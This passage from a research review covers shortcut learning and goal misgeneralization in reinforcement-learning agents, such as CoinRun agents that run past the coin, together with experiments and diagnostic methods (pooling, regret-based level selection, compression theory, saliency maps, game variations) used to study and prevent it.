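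Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, ran such a test on all 16 Procgen games. The standard IMPALA network has most of its parameters in the layer after the convolutions, which has separate weights for every position in the convolutional feature grid. In a network with twice the usual width, this layer holds about 73% of the 1.44 million parameters, and many of its units hardly respond to anything. The researchers averaged each feature over the whole grid before passing it on (global average pooling), which cut the total to about 409,000 parameters.

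The largest network with pooling scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest one without it, and had 35% fewer parameters. On the easy version of the games, the two designs scored similarly on the 200 training levels, but pooling helped more on new ones, so it mainly reduced the generalization gap. On the hard version, it improved scores on both training and new levels. The gains were largest in games where the picture isn't centred on the character. Averaging discards most information about where something appears, so a network can't easily learn a rule tied to one place on the screen. It can still learn some such rules, because convolutional layers can detect the edges of the picture. *Mind the GAP!* likewise found that pooling improved scaled-up agents on Procgen, using the value-based method Rainbow instead of PPO.

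Trumpp and colleagues (2026) varied both image resolution and network width. They rendered Procgen scenes, which are normally 64 by 64 pixels, at five resolutions from 48 to 112 pixels per side. Without pooling, going from 64 to 112 pixels triples the size of the layer after the grid, and the network mostly failed to benefit from the added detail, whereas with pooling the parameter count stays the same. At the best setting for each design, the network with pooling scored 28% higher. Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, and saliency maps showed the policy responding to smaller areas around the important objects.

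This somewhat supports the first explanation in real agents, because a small object that is easier to make out should also be more available. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that agents trained on coarse pictures may learn shortcuts from them, but their experiments included no planted cue. Sharper pictures also make the wall and background clearer, without changing the coin's size relative to them.

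Pooling probably wouldn't fix the problem in CoinRun either. The picture is already centred on the character, and an agent can run right without locating anything on the screen. The new levels in these studies also keep the coin at the right-hand end, so higher scores on them aren't evidence that an agent seeks the coin.

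## How much contrary experience turns an agent to the true cause

No level in the original CoinRun contradicts the rule of running right. Researchers can change that by moving the coin in some of the training levels, and the explanations differ on how many such levels it would take to teach the agent to go for the coin. If the agent runs right only because nothing contradicts that rule, a few should be enough. If the network strongly prefers easy rules, the agent should keep running right as long as this usually works, much as the classifiers of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues kept using a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time.

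### Moving the coin in some of the training levels

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on the moved coin. They trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them on levels where it was always in a random place. They distinguished dying or getting stuck, which they called a failure of capability, from reaching the end of the level without the coin, which they later called goal misgeneralization.

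With 2% of the coins moved, the second failure happened roughly a third as often as it did with none moved. This is an estimate, because the rates appear only in a chart. The failure became rarer still as the share rose, so 2% had not eliminated it. Langosco and colleagues wrote in the 2022 version that 2% "greatly improved" the outcome and that more randomization helps. Later papers sometimes say that 2% prevented the problem, which is a stronger claim than the 2022 version makes.

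An agent loses very little reward by ignoring the moved coins. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got 59.13% of moved coins without any training on them, largely by running into them. If 2% of coins are in random places, an agent that always runs right therefore loses only about 0.8% of its reward (0.02 × 0.41). In the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, even the agent trained on unlimited levels lost nearly 2% of the possible score to other mistakes. Such a small loss probably could not change an agent's behaviour so much if the network's preference for easy rules were overwhelming.

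However, if these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels with a moved coin. At 50 to 500 steps per attempt, 200 million steps would include 8,000 to 80,000 attempts at those levels.

The test also doesn't show which rule replaced the old one. An agent could learn "go to the coin if it is on the screen, otherwise go right", which keeps the shortcut and adds an exception. Such an agent would do well in most levels with a moved coin but might still miss coins that never come into view as it moves right.

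How far the exceptions depart from the usual pattern may matter as much as how many there are. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels that were exceptions. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level could also collect coins anywhere else in the level.

The results in mazes were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was by then an imperfect cue. Agents may have kept relying on location because going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese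 in every training maze, so they could search nearby and lose only a few steps. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end wall, by contrast, has to turn back.

### More levels of the ordinary kind

Training on more ordinary levels makes an agent rely less on cues that change from level to level, but it doesn't reduce reliance on a cue that holds in all of them. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues needed thousands of levels to close most of the generalization gap.

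Researchers usually train Procgen agents on far fewer levels. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), the standard protocol is 200 levels and 25 million steps for the easy version of each game, and 500 levels and 200 million steps for the hard version.

Interpretability researchers looked inside CoinRun networks to see what training on extra levels changes. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features a person can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training levels are diverse enough at that level of abstraction. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features mostly in the network's middle layer, which represents objects such as saws, enemies and coins.

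To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. They split the activity of the middle layer into eight features per network, and two of the researchers judged how consistently each feature picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. These are the averages over both networks, and for the last column also over both judges:

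| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

The networks trained on few levels completed those levels as reliably as the other networks did. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features also concentrated on irrelevant background objects, much like those of the Sonic agent that relied on the timer and scenery.

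The judgments are less reliable than the completion rates. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from the value estimates, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

One of their networks had a feature that clearly picked out coins in ordinary levels, and the coin seemed to raise its value estimate. But when other researchers put this network into levels where the coin had been moved, it ignored the coin and ran right. In those levels no single feature cleanly picked out coins, and several mixed them with saws or coloured ground. This fits the condition in the hypothesis about levels of abstraction, since the training levels varied almost everything about the layout except the coin's position.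 The result also means that finding a coin detector inside a network isn't evidence that the agent seeks coins.

### The price of a better rule, in bits

None of these experiments explains why a certain amount of contrary evidence is enough. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate it for classifiers. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message as briefly as possible. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of $N$ pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting labels, and then the information needed to correct the predictions. In bits, the expected total length is

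$$L(p) + N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule $p$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the rule gives to the right label $y$ for the picture $x$. If the rule gives the right label a probability of 90%, correcting it takes 0.15 bits, and if it gives the right label only 10%, correcting it takes 3.3 bits. The theory assumes that a network ends up with the rule that makes the total shortest.

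The length of the rule is a fixed cost, while the cost of corrections grows with every picture. With little data, a short rule wins even if it is often wrong. The learner changes to a longer rule once the saving on corrections exceeds the extra length, which happens at

$$N = \frac{\text{extra length of the longer rule}}{\text{bits saved per picture}}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A simple cue takes 50 bits to describe and gives the right label 75% of the time. The true cause takes 1,000 bits and is right 90% of the time, because some labels are wrong. A complicated cue, which identifies where each picture came from and uses the peculiarities of that source, takes 5,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Each rule states its own reliability correctly. The total lengths are:

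| Rule | 1,000 pictures | 5,000 pictures | 20,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cue | 861 | 4,106 | 16,276 |
| True cause | 1,469 | 3,345 | 10,380 |
| Complicated cue | 5,081 | 5,404 | 6,616 |

The simple cue gives the shortest message up to about 2,800 pictures, the true cause from there to about 10,300, and the complicated cue beyond that. So more data first helps the learner and then harms it. Beyond about 10,300 pictures, limiting the data would protect the learner from the complicated cue, because its description is too long to be worthwhile for fewer pictures.

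Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large numbers. The digit's shape was the true cause, its colour was a simple cue, and a pattern of pixels along the right edge was a complicated cue. To use the pattern, the network had to memorize a bank of patterns for each source of pictures, and the researchers could vary the bank's size.

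Nobody can calculate the length of each rule exactly, so they estimated it by training networks on pictures in which only one feature was informative. They used increasing amounts of data and added up how much worse each network predicted the next batch of labels than the final network did. By this measure, a rule is short if a network can learn it from few examples. They then trained new networks on the full pictures and shuffled one feature at a time to find out which one each network used.

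Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. As the formula implies, networks abandoned the colour after fewer examples when it agreed with the label less often, and larger banks of patterns were expected to delay the change to the complicated cue. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely. The theory also compares only rules that use separate features. Because the researchers measured each rule's length by training networks on it, the result shows that one can predict a competition between features from how fast a network learns each one alone, but not from the pictures without training.

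The formula combines two of the explanations. The difference in length stands for the network's bias towards easy features, and the saving per picture depends on the data. If the cue is never wrong, the cause saves nothing, and no amount of data leads to a switch. That is the case in the original CoinRun. Suppose instead that the true cause is always right, that it again takes 950 bits more than the cue, and that the cue is wrong in a small share of the examples:

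| Share of exceptions | Bits saved per example | Examples before the switch | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,026 | 203 |
| 2% | 0.141 | 6,717 | 134 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 11,758 | 118 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 83,277 | 83 |
| 0 | 0 | never | none |

The share of exceptions varies a hundredfold, but the number needed varies only between 83 and 203. Each exception counts for more when exceptions are rare, because a rule that is nearly always right makes nearly certain predictions, and a wrong prediction then adds more bits. By this account, any positive share should be enough if the learner sees enough examples, and the classifiers of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues would have kept the simple feature because they had too little data to justify a better rule.

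The account also fits the effect of adding ordinary levels, because a rule that memorizes scenery gets longer with every level, while the rule for avoiding saws stays the same length. More experience in the same few levels would be closer to the harmful case, because the memorizing rule gets no longer while its benefit keeps growing.

Nobody has tested the formula on a reinforcement learning agent, and it isn't obvious whether to count a level, an attempt or a single picture as an example. An agent also gets no label on an exception. If it runs past the coin, it receives no reward and has to find the coin by chance before it can learn what it should have done.

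### Choosing levels that expose the shortcut

If exceptions are rare, the training procedure can look for them and show them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in 2025 with agents in small mazes. Their starting point is regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

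where $V$ is the average return. A policy that follows a shortcut has no regret in levels where the cue and the cause agree, and high regret in levels where they don't.

Ordinary training draws levels at random and tries to raise the average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such training can end with a policy that pursues the cue instead of the true cause. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of the levels separates the two rules, and training stops when the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the cue on every level is good enough for training to stop. For instance, if 1% of levels are exceptions, such a policy can lose at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best can end with it. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In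 CoinRun, when the share was 2%, the shortcut lost about 0.8% of the reward, and most of the failures disappeared anyway.

The alternative is to minimize the largest regret that an adversary could produce by choosing the levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels. If the agent always goes to the corner of a maze, the adversary puts the cheese elsewhere until the agent follows the cheese. A second theorem guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this measure also loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of these levels. The adversary has to maximize regret and not just look for levels with low returns. In a level that nobody can solve, the return is always low but the regret is zero, and training on it teaches nothing. The researchers show that an adversary that minimizes return can leave the shortcut in place.

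For the experiments they built three kinds of maze and trained agents with PPO and a network similar to the one that ran past the coin. The agent saw the maze as a 15-by-15 grid of yes/no values. They varied the share of exceptions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and also trained agents with none and with nothing else. These are the shares that agents needed, with levels drawn at random, before they followed the true cause:

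| Maze | Cue | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys, though only opening chests earns reward | about 10% |

The method was the same in all three, yet the share varied tenfold, so the number of exceptions can't be the only thing that matters. The corner may be an easier cue to learn than the dish, because the agent can head for a fixed corner without looking for anything, whereas a dish is an object in the grid, just as the cheese is. That would fit the first explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how easy the cues were to learn.

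When new levels are drawn throughout training, longer training also brings more exceptions. Under the compression account, agents should therefore eventually learn the true cause, however small the share of exceptions. In the maze with the dish, much longer training made agents only slightly more robust. Either agents learn much more slowly from rare exceptions than the account assumes, or a shortcut they have already learned is harder to replace than one still competing with the true cause.

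Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared training on random levels with two existing methods that select levels by regret. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the corner maze, all versions of both methods worked with 1% exceptions, while random levels required 10%. When given the exact best possible return, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every positive share of exceptions, down to 1 in 100,000.

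The network and the task were unchanged, so the network could learn the true cause all along. Its bias affected how often it needed to see exceptions before it learned from them. In many cases, the agent shifted only partly to the true cause. The researchers took a corner-maze agent from each condition and placed the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained with more exceptions or a better selection method reached the cheese in more of these positions. So an agent may follow the cause in some places and the cue in others.

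In most uses, the best possible return is unknown, so the training procedure has to estimate it, often as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This estimate can miss the regret caused by a strong shortcut, because the agent never achieves the return that would reveal its mistake. Suppose that a maze with many keys and few chests allows a return of 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 because it spends its time on keys. If it gets 1 again, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2, and the adversary discards a level that the agent needs to train on. In the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on random levels.

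Selection also depends on what the level generator can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes to levels could not turn an ordinary level into an exception, so the shortcut persisted when there were no exceptions to start from. When the researchers allowed changes that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented the shortcut even with no exceptions in the original levels. The researchers also assume that the reward remains correct in unusual levels, which may not be true if the designer never considered them. An adversary limited to the original CoinRun generator would never find regret in an agent that runs right. For cases like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as letting an agent ask an expert when its situation is unfamiliar.

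## Can the winning cue be predicted?

If agents always learn the easier feature, knowing how easy each feature is should be enough to predict which one an agent will follow. When the training levels don't determine which feature the agent learns, the outcome may depend partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn cues that are simpler than the true cause or that bring more frequent reward, but they left the question of which cues agents are most likely to learn to future work. Other researchers have since repeated one of their experiments with far more agents.

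### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't rely on its location. They then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line, which forced it to choose between colour and shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. They reported that the behaviour was consistent across several training runs. This suggests that agents prefer colour to shape, as the classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues did.

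*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the game's images for the agent can erase the objects it is choosing between. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives it at 64 by 64, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent can't choose a red line that isn't in its picture, so the preference for the gem is weaker evidence than it seems.

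They therefore built a simpler maze of five by five squares with pure colours and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. After training, each agent played the same 1,000 new mazes. The trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent on its way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted reaching an object first in 80% of the mazes as a full preference for it.

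Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate well. A general preference for colour over shape does not explain these results, because it would have favoured the gem in every case.

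### One colour channel or another

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one. The network can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. On a black background, a green line doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid sees only the yellow gem.

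To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is missing from the green grid. The two preferences were correlated, as predicted, but less closely than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. In a linear fit, one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56).

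Colour channels don't explain all of the agents' preferences. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that used only that grid couldn't choose between them by colour. Shape presumably mattered to some of these agents. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned both colour and shape.

Another result is still unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line was visible only in the red channel. They expected no confusion between colour and shape because the agents had only one channel to choose. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each.

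The original result therefore supports a narrower claim than "agents prefer colour to shape". Most agents trained on the yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, but this depended on the colour of the competing line and, to some extent, on the seed. The standard maze textures contain more of some colours than others, and when the researchers replaced them with grey backgrounds, the difference between the tests with red and green lines disappeared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn a general rule. They still expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a preference between colour and shape.

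### How much depends on the seed

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the highest value in all three colour grids, so the agents could learn the task in even more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

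Searching through so many results will turn up some oddities, and the researchers dismissed one pattern as a statistical accident. But each agent played 1,000 mazes per pair, so a strong preference in one agent is unlikely to be a measurement error. Tests on a few seeds would usually miss such agents. If a behaviour occurs in one training run out of 500, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including it, and it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance.

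In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues reported that agents generally ran past the coin, and did so consistently across several seeds. The results probably differ because running right is much easier to learn than finding a coin, so the starting weights rarely matter, whereas the red and green grids are about equally useful for finding a yellow line. Hermann and colleagues' formula for classifiers likewise predicts no preference between two features when the product of availability and class mean is the same for both. In such cases, the most anyone could predict is the share of training runs that will end with each preference.

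### Measures taken from training alone

Researchers have also tried to predict how well an agent will do on new levels without testing it there. One idea from supervised learning is to use the size of the network's weights. In the linear control problem of Song and colleagues, two policies with similar matrices have similar costs:

$$C(K) - C(K') \le c\,\lVert K - K'\rVert,$$

where $C$ is the cost, $c$ a constant, and $K$ and $K'$ the matrices of the two policies. A policy with a small norm can't react strongly to anything in its input, including irrelevant details, so one might expect its generalization gap to be small.

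For a policy with several layers $K_0, \dots, K_j$, bounds from supervised learning combine the norms of the individual layers. One of them has the form

$$\prod_i \lVert K_i\rVert \;\cdot\; \sum_i \frac{\lVert K_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_i\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\lVert K_i\rVert$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch an input, and $\lVert K_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. The sum on the right grows with the number of layers and the number of directions each layer uses.

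In the experiments, adding layers reduced the generalization gap, but the bound grew quickly. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave both inputs unchanged, so the norm of the combined matrix is 1, but the product of the two separate norms is 100. With five such pairs of layers, the combined norm is still 1 and the product is 10 billion.

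Two other measures that work for deeper networks in supervised learning also failed here. When Song and colleagues widened the layers instead of adding more, only one product of norms was useful. The norm of the combined matrix fell along with the gap, but a network with nonlinear units has no such matrix.

In CoinRun, Song and colleagues tried margins instead. The margin of a decision is the network's output for the action it took minus its highest output for any other action, before the outputs become probabilities. Raw margins can grow simply because the weights grow, so the researchers divided them by a measure of the network's norms:

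$$\frac{F(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} F(x)_i}{R\,\lVert S\rVert_2 / n}$$

$F(x)_y$ is the output for action $y$ on picture $x$, $S$ contains $n$ observations from recent experience, and $R$ is the norm measure. Three versions of $R$ were tried, including one based on how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

None of the three predicted generalization well. In larger networks, the denominator $R$ grew so much that the average margin fell, even though larger networks did better on new levels in these experiments. A margin of 2 divided by an $R$ of 10 gives 0.2, while a margin of 4 divided by an $R$ of 100 gives 0.04. The norms alone were no better, because they generally kept growing as the agent's improvement levelled off. Larger outputs make a likely action even more likely, and nothing in the training objective directly limits them.

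Margins also have a problem specific to agents. A classifier's accuracy depends on each answer separately, but an agent's return depends on a whole sequence of actions. An agent can be overconfident in some situations and lose little reward, while a single mistake in front of a saw ends the episode.

A newer method learns the relationship from examples. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained many PPO agents, tested them on new levels, and then trained a second network to predict those test scores from the agents' weights. One version treated the weights as a picture. The other received summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

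| What the predictor received | Small mazes | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| The weights as a picture | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Statistics for each layer | 0.885 | 0.568 |

Even the better result for CoinRun, a correlation of 0.568, accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores (0.568² = 0.32). Moulin and Elbers then added the predicted score to PPO's training objective. This improved average performance on new levels across 30 agents per environment.

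The predictor needs a large collection of agents with known test scores, 3,000 for CoinRun. Each of those agents trained for only 150,000 steps on 20 levels, compared with 25 million steps in the usual protocol for the easy version. Some of the variation in scores may therefore reflect how well each agent had learned to play the game at all.

Even a perfect prediction of the score would not show which cue the agent learned, because an agent that only runs right also scores well on ordinary new CoinRun levels.

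### Candidate predictors

The methods in this table predict either the winning cue or something that researchers have used as a guide to generalization. Several come from the classifier experiments described earlier.

| Candidate | What it needs | Tests on reinforcement learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a linear classifier can read a feature from the untrained network | Labelled pictures | None |
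| How well a feature matches the network's kernel (the 2026 availability score) | Labelled pictures | None |
| How many parameters or examples a network needs to learn each feature alone | Separate training on each feature | None |
| How much value each feature should gain in training, according to Brown and Young's model | The agent's training history | Yes, for preferences between objects in small mazes |
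| How often the cue accompanies the task | Training data with a known cue | Yes, by Yang and colleagues, with language models that use tools |
| Norm bounds and margins | The trained network and, for margins, its recent experience | Yes, by Song and colleagues; poor predictors of the gap |
| Patterns in the weights | Many trained agents with known test scores | Yes, by Moulin and Elbers; they predict the score and not the cue |
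| An agent's choice between two other objects | The trained agent | Yes, by Ramanauskas and Şimşek; R-squared of 0.56 |

Brown and Young's model comes closest to predicting an agent's choice of feature from its training. But they trained only one agent for each training history, so their experiments can't show how much of the remaining error is due to the seed. The maze results with yellow lines suggest that the seed's share could be large when two features are about equally easy to learn.

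Yang and colleagues varied how strongly an irrelevant cue in a question correlated with the need for a particular tool. The language model's shortcut weakened as the correlation fell and largely disappeared below about 80%. Such a threshold would be useful for prediction, but it probably depends on the task, because the model's skill with the tool and the meaning of the cue also mattered. Yang and colleagues also suggest that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. They tested this on artificial data and have not confirmed it at a larger scale.

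### What a saliency map can show

Since predictions are unreliable, researchers usually try to identify the cue after training. Many use saliency maps, like those that drew attention to the timer in Sonic. A program makes these maps by calculating how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each pixel, or by blurring or covering part of the picture and measuring how the output changes.

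*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used these maps to explain agents' behaviour. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. In 40 of the claims, researchers used the maps to propose or support an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

They then tested some plausible explanations on agents that played two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to tunnel through the wall so the ball gets behind it. The saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If so, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel. But when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the tunnel's position, even when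 they also moved the ball and paddle.

In Amidar, where the player walks along passages and avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the score in four ways, including random values and a countdown from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, so it did use the displayed score. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and it correlated only very weakly with the loss of reward. The saliency map correctly identified a cue the agent used but did not show how the agent used it.

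Watching Amidar gave the impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. A third test measured this over 1,000 frames and found no such relationship for the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their salience.

The maps mislead partly because blurring or covering pixels creates pictures that the game would never produce, and the network's response to them may not reflect how it plays. Another reason is that the same highlighted area can fit several rules the agent might be following. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. Yet the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that understands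 the game. The computer opponent always moves towards the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's position. The same correlation affects agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, according to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025).

### Changing one feature at a time

Experiments that change the game itself are more reliable. Blüml and colleagues created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The ball remains visible, so an agent that follows the ball should have no difficulty. Other variations stop the traffic on a road that the player must cross, or move the shields in Space Invaders by a few pixels.

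Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent, including DQN and PPO, on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind scored substantially lower on average than on the original games. Most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so the scores are unlikely to have dropped because the task became harder. In the same study, 128 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a changed version. They adapted much better than the agents.

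A lower score alone doesn't identify the cue, because an agent may fail simply from never having seen a road with stationary cars. The Pong variation is more informative because the researchers had a specific cue in mind and changed only that cue.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, offer a way to separate reliance on a cue from a task that has simply become too hard. Their method has four steps:

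1. Find the critical states, in which the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state it could reach with its next action. These often come just before a reward.
2. Train a second DQN network that hides a different random subset of features in each episode, so that it learns a separate policy for every subset.
3. Change one feature at a time in each critical state, and keep the changes that lead to situations the agent has rarely or never seen.
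4. Run the original policy and the policies for the subsets from each changed state. If the original fails but a policy that ignores some feature succeeds, the task is still solvable, and the original policy probably relies on a misleading correlation.

The researchers tested the method on a task in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that usually indicated the destination, and trained a policy that relied on the description and ignored the destination. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four of them, one for each possible destination, where the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. It flagged none of the pick-ups, for which the destination doesn't matter. In a traffic task, it flagged a policy that followed the car in front through a red light. After the researchers retrained the policies to use the right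 features in those situations, the method flagged nothing.

The test was fairly easy because Gajcin and Dusparic had built the faulty policies on purpose by randomizing the feature that the agent should have used. They also chose the subsets to compare and interpreted the flagged states by hand. The taxi's five features have 32 subsets, of which they used four, and each additional feature doubles the number. An agent that plays from images has no such list of features. A researcher first has to decide which objects or properties might matter and then find a way to change each one in the game, so a cue that nobody thinks of changing will go unnoticed.
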